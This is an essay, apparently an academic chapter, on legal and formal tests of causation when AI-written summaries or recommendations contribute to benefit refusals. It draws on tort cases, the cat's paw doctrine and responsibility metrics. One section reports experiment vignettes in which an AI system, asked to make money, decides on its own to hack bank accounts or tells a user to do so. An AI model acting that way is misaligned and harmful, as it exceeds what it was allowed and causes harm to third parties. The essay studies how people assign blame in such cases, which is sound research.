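British courts have relaxed the but-for test in a different way. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust for eight years. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no known way of preventing it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for the worker because the grinder dust had made a material contribution to his disease. He did not have to prove that he would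 have stayed healthy without it. In *McGhee v National Coal Board*, the House of Lords later said that a contributing cause need not have been enough by itself to cause the harm.

An officer who gives five reasons for refusing a benefit, one of them the system's risk score, presents a case similar to *Bonnington*, because reasons can accumulate as the dust did. But the lung disease in *Bonnington* gets worse with each exposure, whereas a refusal is all or nothing. Judges disagreed for years about whether the *Bonnington* rule covers "indivisible" harms of this kind. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held in *Holmes v Poeton* that it does. The claimant, Mr Holmes, had developed Parkinson's disease after working with a solvent. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains that a wrongdoer who contributes materially to an indivisible injury can now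 be liable for all of it. However, the claimant must first prove that the substance can cause the disease, and Mr Holmes could not.

One of the judges imagined a patient who has 100 units of a certain type of nerve cell and becomes ill when 70 are gone. If the solvent destroyed 35 units, a court could easily find a material contribution. If it destroyed one, the answer would be less obvious. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objects that the number of units destroyed does not settle whether the solvent contributed, because nobody can tell which loss triggered the disease. An officer with five reasons for a refusal may likewise not know which of them was decisive. Turton (2015), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test, and prefers to analyse these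 cases with NESS.

*McGhee* went further than *Bonnington*. It concerned something the employer had failed to do, so it is closer to the missing letter. Mr McGhee worked in a brick kiln and had to cycle home covered in dust because there were no showers, and he developed dermatitis. Medical experts agreed that washing would have reduced the risk, but could not say whether it would have prevented the disease. He won anyway, and judges now generally read the decision as accepting a material increase in risk in place of proof of causation. In *Fairchild* (2002) the House of Lords applied this approach to workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Several employers had wrongly exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not show whose asbestos was responsible.

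If the same rule covered benefits, the claimant would only have to show that the faulty summary had materially raised her risk of refusal. Courts seem unlikely to extend it this way, because they have confined it to causes that work in the same way. In *Wilsher*, the House of Lords refused to apply the rule where excess oxygen was only one of five possible causes of a premature baby's blindness. An omitted letter, a misread form and a sceptical officer are also different kinds of cause.

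Uncertainty about a refusal is also more likely to come from poor records than from the limits of science. A department that deleted the summary does not deserve the benefit of the doubt, so arguably it should have to prove that the summary had no effect. *Bonnington* weighs against this, because the House of Lords refused to reverse the burden of proof merely because an employer had broken a safety rule.

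### Six refusals that nobody can prove

Nobody can rerun the officer's decision, but a department can compare refusal rates across many claims. Suppose officers refuse 20 of every 100 claims without AI summaries and 26 of every 100 similar claims with them, and that the summaries never prevent a refusal. Then officers would have refused 20 of those 26 claims anyway, and the other six claimants lost the benefit because of the summaries.

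A refused claimant who knows only these figures has a six in 26 chance, or 23%, of being one of the six, but the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. All 26 would therefore fail to prove causation, although the summaries harmed six of them. Over 10,000 claims, 600 people would lose their benefit because of the summaries, and the department would owe them nothing.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the summaries never prevent a refusal. If they caused 14 refusals and prevented eight, the rate would still rise from 20 to 26, but 14 of the 26 refusals (54%) would be due to the summaries. We can't tell from the two rates alone whether the summaries prevented any refusals.

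Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and toxic substances, and some have adopted a doubling-of-risk rule. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, then more than half of the cases among exposed people are due to it, so it probably caused any particular case. To meet this test, the summaries would have to raise the refusal rate from 20 in 100 to more than 40. At 42, the summaries would account for 22 of the 42 refusals (52%), and all 42 claimants could prove causation, including the 20 whose claims would have failed anyway. At 39, they would account for 19 of the 39 refusals (49%), and no claimant could prove causation.

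In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips, president of the UK Supreme Court, accepted the logic of the doubling-of-risk rule but thought that a risk only just over double was a tenuous basis for a finding. The case concerned Enid Costello, who died of mesothelioma after light exposure to asbestos at the factory where she worked. The trial judge found that this exposure had raised her risk by 18%, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, and dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. Her daughter eventually won only because the *Fairchild* rule applies to mesothelioma.

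Judges also distrust statistics that have no connection to the particular event. Lord Phillips repeated an old example of a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. If an unidentified taxi knocks someone down, the 75% chance that it was blue does not prove the case against the blue company without more evidence, such as a dent in a blue taxi.

Evidence about the individual can also help a claimant whose statistics are too weak. In a draft of section 28 of the Restatement Third, the American Law Institute calls any fixed requirement to show a doubling "usually inappropriate", because ruling out other causes can make it more likely that the substance caused a particular illness. A benefit claimant can use her summary in a similar way. Suppose the summaries left out important evidence in eight of the 26 refused claims, including all six refusals due to the summaries. If she can show that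 hers was one of the eight, the probability that the summary caused her refusal rises from 23% to 75%. Unlike the figure for the taxis, this one reflects facts about her own case. If the department withholds the summary, it also withholds the evidence she needs.

Another response is to compensate people for the chance they lost. Each of the 26 claimants would receive 23% of the value of the benefit, so the department would pay the right total, about six full benefits. But the six people it harmed would get less than a quarter of their loss, and the other 20 would be paid for a loss the summaries did not cause.

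The House of Lords rejected this approach in *Hotson* (1987). A boy had injured his hip falling out of a tree, and the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge held that the hospital had deprived him of a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his permanent disability. The Lords held instead that the fall had already determined whether doctors could save the hip, and that they probably could not.

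Courts do sometimes compensate for lost chances when the uncertainty is about what would have happened next. Lord Hoffmann's examples are the outcomes of a beauty contest and a lawsuit. A benefit claim is more like a lawsuit than an injured hip, because the result depends on how someone would have judged the evidence. Loss of chance therefore fits the benefit claimant's case better than the boy's.

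### Compared with what?

The figure of 20 refusals without AI summaries depends on what officers would do instead of reading them. When the AI makes a recommendation, the natural comparison is the same officer reading the same file without it, but when the AI omits something, someone has to decide what it should have included.

The legal scholar David Fischer argues that omissions are always harder to test than acts, because one must also ask whether the missing safeguard would have worked. If a railway fails to fit a spark catcher, for example, one must ask whether it would have stopped the spark that started the fire. Wright replies that the same question arises if someone damages a spark catcher already fitted. He is right that acts also need a what-if comparison, but summaries still pose a particular problem, because one must choose between several plausible comparisons.

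Suppose the department measures refusals under three alternatives to the AI summary, which leads to 26 refusals per 100 claims.

| What officers would otherwise do | Refusals per 100 claims | Effect of the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full file | 20 | 6 more refusals |
| Read a summary by a colleague | 25 | 1 more refusal |
| Skim the file in the time available | 28 | 2 fewer refusals |

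The AI tool looks harmful in the first comparison, almost harmless in the second and beneficial in the third. The result for a single claim also depends on the comparison. An officer reading the whole file would have found the doctor's letter, a colleague might have left it out of a summary too, and an officer skimming 60 pages could easily have missed it.

The parties in *XYZ v Schering*, a case the Supreme Court discussed in *Sienkiewicz*, had to choose a baseline of this kind. Women who had suffered blood clots sued over a newer type of contraceptive pill. The court had to decide whether the newer pill more than doubled the risk of clots compared with the older type, which the women had formerly taken, rather than compared with taking no pill.

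Wright would compare what happened with what would have happened under the smallest change that made the conduct non-negligent. For the benefit claim, that change depends on the department's duty. If its only duty was to produce accurate summaries, the right comparison is a summary that mentions the letter. If officers had to read all the evidence, as the government says asylum decision-makers must, the right comparison is a full reading.

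This also prevents a department from choosing a baseline that makes its software look better. If the department introduced the summaries and halved the time allowed for each claim at the same time, comparing officers who used the summaries with officers who skimmed the files under the new limit would hide the effect of the shorter time. Where no duty sets a standard for reading the file, tort law offers no obvious way to choose a baseline.

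## Who answers when a person acts on another's advice or information?

Even if the claimant proves that the missing letter affected the refusal, the developer of the summary tool can reply that the officer was free to allow the claim and chose not to. The department has to answer for its officers anyway, but it can use the same argument to deny that its software took part. Judges have heard versions of this defence for well over a century, in cases where one person causes harm by influencing another's decision.

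### When a free choice breaks the chain

Lawyers call a later act that relieves an earlier actor of responsibility a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act". In Hart and Honoré's best-known version of the principle, the first person is normally not responsible for the result if a second person, not acting together with the first, makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation the first created. The House of Lords adopted this view in *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a drug addict injected himself and died. The man who supplied the drug had put no pressure on him, so the judges did not treat the supplier as having caused the injection.

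*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on such cases in criminal law, traces the principle to a belief in human autonomy. Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer who defended it, accepted that other people influence what we do and that scientists can study how, but he thought the last person to choose freely was responsible, rather than those who came before. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) that Hart and Honoré believed judges draw such distinctions from everyday thinking about causes. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that psychological experiments support the special weight Hart and Honoré gave to human choice.

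For AI, the most important of the three conditions is that the choice must be informed. An officer who reads the whole file before accepting the system's recommendation makes an informed choice, but one who relies on a summary that omits the doctor's letter does not. The developer can hardly use the second officer's choice as a defence when its own product left that officer uninformed.

There are also exceptions for people who influence a fully informed choice. Someone who counsels or procures a crime is guilty as an accomplice, even though the main offender acts freely. Hart and Honoré recognised a looser relation than ordinary causing, in which one person gives another a reason to act by persuading, advising, deceiving or threatening them. The second person still chooses, but partly because of what the first said. A recommendation and a drafted set of reasons both fit this relation. Leaving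 out a letter fits less well, because it removes a reason to allow the claim rather than adding a reason to refuse it.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* also argues that the principle fits the decided cases badly. Courts have held a gunman responsible for the death of a hostage he used as a shield, even though a police officer deliberately fired the shot that killed the hostage. In *Wallace*, a woman attacked a former lover with acid, and after months of constant pain he asked doctors in Belgium for euthanasia, who assessed him and agreed. The trial judge thought that these careful choices ruled out a murder charge, but the Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury to decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder.

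If foreseeability matters, the officer's choice is a weak defence for the department, because a department can expect its officers to rely on the summaries it gives them.

### A false statement need not be the only cause

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a loan made for two reasons. A company's directors issued a circular inviting loans, which they said they would use to finish alterations to its buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish. In fact they needed the money to pay pressing debts. Mr Edgington lent partly because of the circular and partly because he wrongly believed the company's property would secure his loan. He admitted that he would not have lent without that belief, so the directors argued that his own mistake had caused his loss.

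All three judges rejected the argument. Lord Justice Bowen said that a false statement need not be the sole cause of the decision if it "materially contributed" to it. The victim's other reasons then do not help the person who made the statement. By the same reasoning, a department could not show that its summary was irrelevant merely by pointing to the officer's other grounds for refusal.

The judges also had to decide whether Mr Edgington had relied on the circular. He testified that he had, and Bowen found this likely because the first thing anyone asks before lending money is what it is for. A tribunal could reason the same way about the benefit claim. An officer deciding whether someone is disabled will want to know what the claimant's doctor thinks, so a summary that hides the doctor's opinion probably mattered, even if nobody recorded the officer's thoughts.

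The circular also mentioned one mortgage on the company's property but left out a second, for £5,000, that was due in two months. Bowen thought that mentioning only one implied there was no other, which made the circular untrue on this point. But he found no dishonesty in the omission, and Lord Justice Cotton would not have held the directors liable for the omission alone. A summary that lists two medical reports and omits a third can mislead in the same way, because an officer will naturally assume that the file contains only two.

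A claim for deceit requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Software has no such state of mind. A department might be reckless if it knows some summaries are faulty and does not care, but not if it was merely careless.

Cancelling a contract is easier than winning damages for deceit. In English law, a person who relied on an innocent misstatement can sometimes cancel the contract, even if they passed up a chance to check the facts. This is a better model for the benefit claim. The claimant mainly wants a fresh decision, and she should not need to prove that anyone was dishonest to get one. It also should not count against her that the officer could have opened the file. She is in a weaker position than Mr Edgington, who could testify about what had persuaded him, because the software misled the officer while she bore the loss.

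### Advice, information and the mountaineer's knee

English judges limit how far people who carelessly give faulty advice or information must answer for what others do with it. Lord Hoffmann illustrated the limit with a story about a mountaineer, which the UK Supreme Court retold in *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017). Before a difficult climb, the mountaineer asks a doctor to check his knee. The doctor examines it carelessly and declares it fit. The mountaineer would have stayed at home if he had known the truth, but he goes and is injured in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. The examination was a but-for cause of the injury, but the doctor is not liable, as Estates Gazette reports in *A law firm was not liable for losses*.

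In the 1997 House of Lords case usually known as SAAMCO, lenders had relied on careless property valuations. Lord Hoffmann distinguished advising someone on what to do from supplying information for a decision they will make themselves. A careless adviser is responsible for all the foreseeable losses from the course of action, while someone who carelessly supplies information is responsible only for the consequences of the information being wrong.

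Suppose a valuer says that a property is worth £10 million when it is worth £8 million. A bank lends against it, the market falls, and the bank loses £5 million. If the valuer only supplied the figure, they owe at most £2 million, the amount of the error. If their job was to advise the bank whether to lend, they could owe all £5 million. In SAAMCO, one firm valued a £5 million property at £15 million. Its £10 million error was larger than the lender's loss, so it had to pay the whole loss.

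The limit can also reduce a claim to nothing. In *Hughes-Holland*, Richard Gabriel, a businessman, lent £200,000 to a builder he knew. His solicitor's document wrongly said that the money would help to develop a disused heating tower, but the builder meant to use most of it to pay off a bank loan. Mr Gabriel would not have lent the money if he had known, and he lost nearly all of it. The Supreme Court accepted that spending £200,000 on the development would not have made the property more valuable. Mr Gabriel received no damages because he would have lost his money even if the document had been correct.

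The same method applies to the disability claim. If the summary had been accurate and the file had really contained no supporting letter, the refusal would probably have been right, and the claimant would have lost nothing she was entitled to. Her loss therefore comes from the summary being wrong. But if the officer had also misunderstood the rules and would have refused any claim like hers, she would have lost the benefit even with an accurate summary, so the error in the summary would not account for her loss.

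In *Hughes-Holland*, Lord Sumption explained Lord Hoffmann's distinction between "advice" and "information" cases. He thought the labels described it poorly, because most advice contains information. In an advice case, the adviser has to work out which matters are relevant to the decision. In an information case, the client does that and the informant supplies a limited part of the material. This explanation counts against treating the supplier of a summary as less responsible than someone who makes a recommendation just because a summary looks like information and a recommendation looks like advice.

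By this standard, a risk score resembles a valuation, because it is one figure that the officer considers alongside others. A tool that condenses 60 pages into one has to select the facts relevant to the claim. If the officer reads only that page, the tool has done much of an adviser's work without recommending anything. An officer who reads the file and uses the page as a reminder still judges which facts are relevant.

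The Supreme Court loosened the distinction in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The society bought long-term interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in the cost of borrowing. From 2006 its auditors, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised that it could use an accounting method that hid swings in its capital. After the auditors discovered the error in 2013, the society no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid more than £32 million to get out of the swaps. The lower courts held that the auditors were not responsible for this cost.

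All seven justices disagreed. They held that the line between advice and information is not a rigid rule, and that imagining the information to be correct is only a way to check the answer. Judges should first identify the purpose of the duty and the risk it was meant to guard against. The auditors' advice was meant to tell the society whether its business model could work under the accounting and capital rules, and the loss arose because it could not. The society still recovered only half its loss, because it had pursued its plan too ambitiously.

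Judges determine the purpose of advice objectively, from the reason it was given, which would make it harder for a department to avoid responsibility by renaming its software. If officers receive a summary so that they can decide without reading 60 pages, the summary's purpose is to inform that decision, even if the department calls it an aid to case working.

The claimant would still have trouble using these cases herself, because they depend on a duty that one person owes to another. The bank and the building society were the clients, relied on what they were told, made the decisions and suffered the losses. The developer's client is the department, which has lost nothing and may have saved money. In another case discussed in *Hughes-Holland*, the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to outside investors who relied on their report to buy shares. The claimant is even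 further from the developer than those investors were from the auditors, because she never saw or relied on the summary. The cases help show which part of a loss comes from faulty information, but she would need some other law to claim against the developer.

### A biased report and an unbiased manager

American employment law covers cases where the person who influences a decision and the person who makes it work for the same organisation. Vincent Staub, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), was a hospital technician and army reservist. His supervisor and her boss resented the time he spent on military duty. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning, which he said was based on an invented rule, and her boss later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, had no bias against reservists. She reviewed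 his personnel file and fired him, giving the breach of the warning as the reason.

Staub sued under a federal law that forbids employers to treat military service as a motivating factor in dismissals, and a jury awarded him $57,640. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award. Under its precedents, an employer was liable for a subordinate's bias only if the decider relied blindly on that subordinate, but Buck had also spoken to one of Staub's colleagues and read Staub's file. Lawyers call cases like this "cat's paw" cases, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire and then takes them, leaving the cat with burned paws.

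The Supreme Court reversed the Seventh Circuit's decision. Justice Scalia wrote that a decider's use of judgement does not stop an earlier act from being a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to count. An injury can have several such causes. Buck's judgement did not replace the earlier acts as the cause, because only an unforeseeable event of independent origin could do that. If a decider's judgement were enough, an employer could protect itself by having an official isolated from the employee's supervisors review the file before each dismissal.

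The hospital also argued that an independent investigation should shield it from liability. Scalia refused to make this a general rule. An employer is not liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report, which the statute requires the employer to prove. But if the investigator relies on facts from the biased supervisor, the employer has in effect delegated part of the factfinding to that supervisor.

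Justice Alito agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He pointed out that a judge who believes a witness does not delegate part of the judgment to that witness. He would have treated the employer as delegating its decision only where the official rubber-stamps a recommendation or ignores a warning that the information may be tainted. The majority replied that a witness is an outsider to the events on trial, while the supervisor was using authority that the hospital had given her.

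This reply fits an AI summary well, because the department chose the tool and used it to present the facts. An officer who reviews the case by rereading the summary is in much the same position as Buck, who read a file containing the supervisor's warning. Under Scalia's reasoning, the review would help the department only if it established that the refusal was justified apart from the summary.

Cat's paw liability nevertheless requires that the supervisor meant the biased act to lead to a dismissal or some other penalty. If the supervisor had written the report out of bias but had not intended to get Staub fired, Scalia thought that bias might be a "causal factor" in the dismissal but not a motivating one. A program tuned to write short summaries does not intend to get anyone's claim refused, so the missing letter would not qualify. The doctrine might apply to a manager who deliberately tuned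 the tool to leave out evidence from certain claimants. The Court left open whether a biased report from an ordinary co-worker would be enough, and software is not legally an agent of the employer.

The employer is not liable merely because a report was a causal factor in a decision, but that causal role might still be enough to create a duty to disclose or explain.

### The doctor between the drug company and the patient

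Under the learned intermediary rule in US law, the maker of a prescription drug can normally fulfil its duty to warn about side effects by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and can weigh the risks. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in *Sterling Drug v Cornish* (1966), where a drug containing chloroquine had damaged a patient's eyesight. The court upheld an award against the manufacturer, which had not warned doctors properly. Even if the warning was inadequate, a claim can fail if the doctor already knew of the risk and prescribed the drug anyway, because a better warning would not have changed the outcome.

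An AI developer could argue that the benefits officer was a learned intermediary, because the developer had warned the department about omissions and left the decision to a trained person. But a warning is only useful if the intermediary can act on it. A doctor warned that a drug can harm the eyes can examine the patient's eyes, but an officer warned that summaries sometimes leave out evidence cannot tell which ones do without going back to the file.

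Courts have also refused to apply the rule when nobody exercised individual judgement. In *Reyes v Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby in Texas developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The nurse had read the manufacturer's warning but did not pass it on, and no doctor had considered the risk to this child. The court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached the family. An officer who approves hundreds of draft refusals a day is more like the nurse than the prescribing doctor. On that reasoning, the developer could not rely on the officer's presence and should make sure the claimant herself is warned.

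The rule also assumes that the intermediary works for the person at risk. Patients can usually choose their doctor, who owes them a duty of care, but the claimant cannot choose the officer, who works for the organisation that deployed the software.

### How people assign causation between an AI system and its user

Hart and Honoré held that courts rely on ordinary ideas about causes, so it matters how ordinary people judge these cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

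In the first experiment, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decides by itself to hack accounts. On average, the 50 participants gave the system a causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who made the decision. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the user's rating rose to 82 and the system's fell to 62. When the system chose the goal of getting money as well as the method, its rating was 78, about the same as when it chose only the method.

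The third experiment, with 160 new participants, is the most relevant to advice because it swapped the roles. In one version, the AI system tells a man to make money by hacking the bank, and he does it. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank. The table compares its causal ratings with those from the second experiment.

| Story | AI system | Human |
|---|---|---|
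| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 62 | 82 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 56 | 84 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 27 | 93 |

When one party gave a full order and the other followed it, participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role. A human who gave the order scored 82, while an AI system that gave it scored 56. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a machine has little choice but to obey, whereas a person can refuse. This comparison is a little less secure than the others because it is between two separately recruited groups whose average ages differed by about seven years.

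Where the AI system ordered the hacking, participants thought the crime about as unlikely without the system (31 out of 100) as without the man (29). They still gave the man a causal rating 28 points higher than the system's, and a blame rating of 87 against the system's 57. They accepted that the system had made a difference but held the man more responsible. A tribunal that relied on common sense might do the same and underestimate what the software contributed.

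The last two experiments tested the effect of adding parties to the story. In the fourth, the developer had released the system despite tests showing it could help attack banks. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave this developer a causal rating of 78 and the user 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the version where the user merely asked for money, the developer had skipped adequate security tests. Adding this failure lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 but hardly affected the system's. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the same system as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The rating of the user who asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. A deployer could therefore look less responsible just because someone described its software in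 more detail.

Carro and Lagnado take their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, since participants still held people responsible even when an AI system had chosen the harmful act. The results show whom people blame, which may differ from whom they ought to blame.

The stories also differ greatly from the benefits office case. None of the five experiments included a person who acted in good faith on a page with an important fact missing. In the role-swapped versions, the man knew that he was robbing a bank, so his choice was about as free, deliberate and informed as a choice can be. Participants still gave the AI system a causal rating of 56 when it had ordered the crime, even though the man's choice should have made the system's part easy to disregard.

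## Can the AI's share in a decision be measured?

Carro and Lagnado found that people's ratings of who caused an outcome can shift when only the description of the software changes. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed calculating a party's share with a formula, so that two people who enter the same data get the same answer. One formula measures how far a contribution was from being decisive, another measures how well the machine's output predicts the outcome, and a third compares errors with and without the AI.

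### How close a contribution came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, but each voter still seems to bear some responsibility for the result. Their formula is:

**degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)**

A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contribution became decisive. In the 6–5 vote k is 0, so each voter in the majority scores 1. In the 11–0 vote five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0, including a vote for the loser. The test is related to NESS but measures degrees, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares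 the two.

Suppose a panel of two officers and an AI system decides benefit claims by majority. If all three vote to refuse, the system's vote scores 1/2, because one officer would have to switch for that vote to be decisive. If the officers split, the system's vote decides the outcome and scores 1. If the system votes to allow the claim and both officers vote to refuse it, the system's vote scores 0.

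These scores assume that the three votes are independent. If the officers see the system's vote first and copy it, changing that vote changes all three, and the system scores 1 for the same 3–0 result. Chockler and Halpern accept that the choice of variables may not be obvious. In their example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, the child whose rock arrives first scores 1/2 in a simple model and 1 in a more detailed one. The formula is therefore useful only once someone has found out which votes each officer saw before voting.

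The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose the officer refuses a claim when the reasons against it reach three points, and the file contains three separate findings worth one point each. A recommendation to refuse scores 1/2 whether it is worth three points or one, because in either case it would be decisive if one finding were missing. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, which would raise the three-point recommendation to 3/4 and leave the one-point recommendation at 1/2. They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure does match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

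A party's degree of blame is the average of its degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible before acting, or should have thought possible. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If a department should know that five summaries in 100 leave out something that would change the result, its degree of blame for passing on an unchecked summary is 1/20.

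One can also calculate blame after the event. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour then catches a cold, the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, so a $300 loss would cost him $100. By the same arithmetic, the refused benefit claimants would receive 6/26 of the benefit as compensation for a lost chance.

### How well the machine's output predicts the outcome

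Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, work from many decisions instead of one. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. An even choice between two outcomes has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. In its simplest version, their formula is:

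**human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's output. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. Suppose a department refuses half of all claims, and an officer follows the system's recommendation 90% of the time, whether it is to approve or refuse. Without the recommendation, the uncertainty is one bit. With it, the uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the human share is about 47%. If the officer follows 99% of recommendations, the human share falls to about 8%.

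Douer and Meyer used the formula to study weapons that need an operator's approval. They modelled a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is at telling targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%, although the operator always has the final say. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly both with the shares calculated from people's behaviour and with how responsible they felt. The exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on systems that were much better at it.

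The formula needs the pattern over many cases, so it cannot be applied to a single event, such as the one refusal a claimant cares about. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) compares three estimates of the probability that something is true. The first uses only the system's information, the second uses only the person's own information, and the third combines both as a rational person would. The closer the combined estimate is to the system's, the smaller the human share.

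In the paper's example, the chance of a real problem is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the operator's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. The human share in the decision is 79%. The operator ignored the alarm and there was a problem, but by the paper's calculation ignoring it was entirely reasonable.

If a benefits officer reads only the summary, the combined estimate is the same as the system's, so the human share is zero, which seems right. But the share would be zero whether the summary was faithful or left out the doctor's letter.

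### Agreement without influence

A more basic weakness of the entropy formula is that it counts agreement between the officer and the machine as the machine's contribution, even if the officer never looked at its output. Two competent readers of the same file will often reach the same result independently.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how much seeing a software recommendation affects a judge's decision. The trial covered hearings at which a judge decides whether an arrested person may go free on a signature or must deposit cash. Software calculated a recommendation in every case, based mainly on age and criminal history, but the judge saw it only in a random subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and in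 75.5% of the 948 where it was shown.

The entropy formula gives the judge a share of about 91% in these cases when the software's recommendation was hidden and 83% when it was shown. The software therefore gets a share of about 9% in decisions the judge made without seeing its recommendation. When the judge did see it, about half of the software's 17% share could also come from the judge agreeing with the recommendation without being influenced by it.

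Separating reliance on an AI from agreement with it requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that someone adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. They treat reliance as undefined when the person's answer and the recommendation agree from the start. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly sorts cases by the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision, which separates people who switched from people who already agreed.

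The table shows two imaginary officers who each decide 100 claims, with refusals and awards evenly split.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system before seeing its recommendation | 80 | 95 |
| Disagreed, then switched to its answer | 15 | 0 |
| Disagreed and kept their own answer | 5 | 5 |
| Final agreement | 95 | 95 |
| Human share by the entropy formula | 29% | 29% |
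| Reliance as Guo and colleagues define it | 75% | 0% |

The system changed 15 of Officer A's decisions and none of Officer B's, but the entropy formula cannot tell them apart.

A department could collect this evidence by requiring officers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This would probably also make them think harder, so the records would reflect a somewhat better process than the old one. The method works only when the AI gives a verdict. If an officer forms the provisional view from an AI summary, the summary has already influenced that view before the officer records it.

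### Dividing the blame among several parties

The entropy formula divides a decision between a person and a machine, but a refusal may involve two officers, a department and a developer. For larger groups, researchers often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost among the people who produced it. Each party's share is the average amount it adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

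Suppose the department refuses a claim if either the AI system or both officers vote against it, and all three do. Reversing the refusal would require the system and at least one officer to change their votes. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the three a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects to such ties because only one party belongs to every group that could have changed the result. A Shapley calculation takes that into account. The three could change their votes one at a time in six possible orders, and the system's change completes the reversal in four of them, so the system gets 2/3 and each officer gets 1/6.

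Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply the Shapley value to blame. They first ask how far the group could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and at what cost. The Shapley value is the only way to divide that blame that satisfies three conditions:

- the shares add up to the group's total
- renaming the parties changes nothing
- a party that contributes more to every possible group's blame in one scenario than in another gets at least as large a share there.

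They illustrate the method with a committee of seven that votes down a bill everyone wanted to pass. One member who voted no gets a blame score of 0.073, while another with the same beliefs, who would have given up only a quarter as much by changing sides, gets 0.120. They also discuss the philosopher David Cooper's view that some blame cannot be divided, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. A missing letter and a hurried officer may combine in this way. If neither would have led to a refusal without the other, scoring each at one half reflects the symmetry of the calculation more than anything learned about the case.

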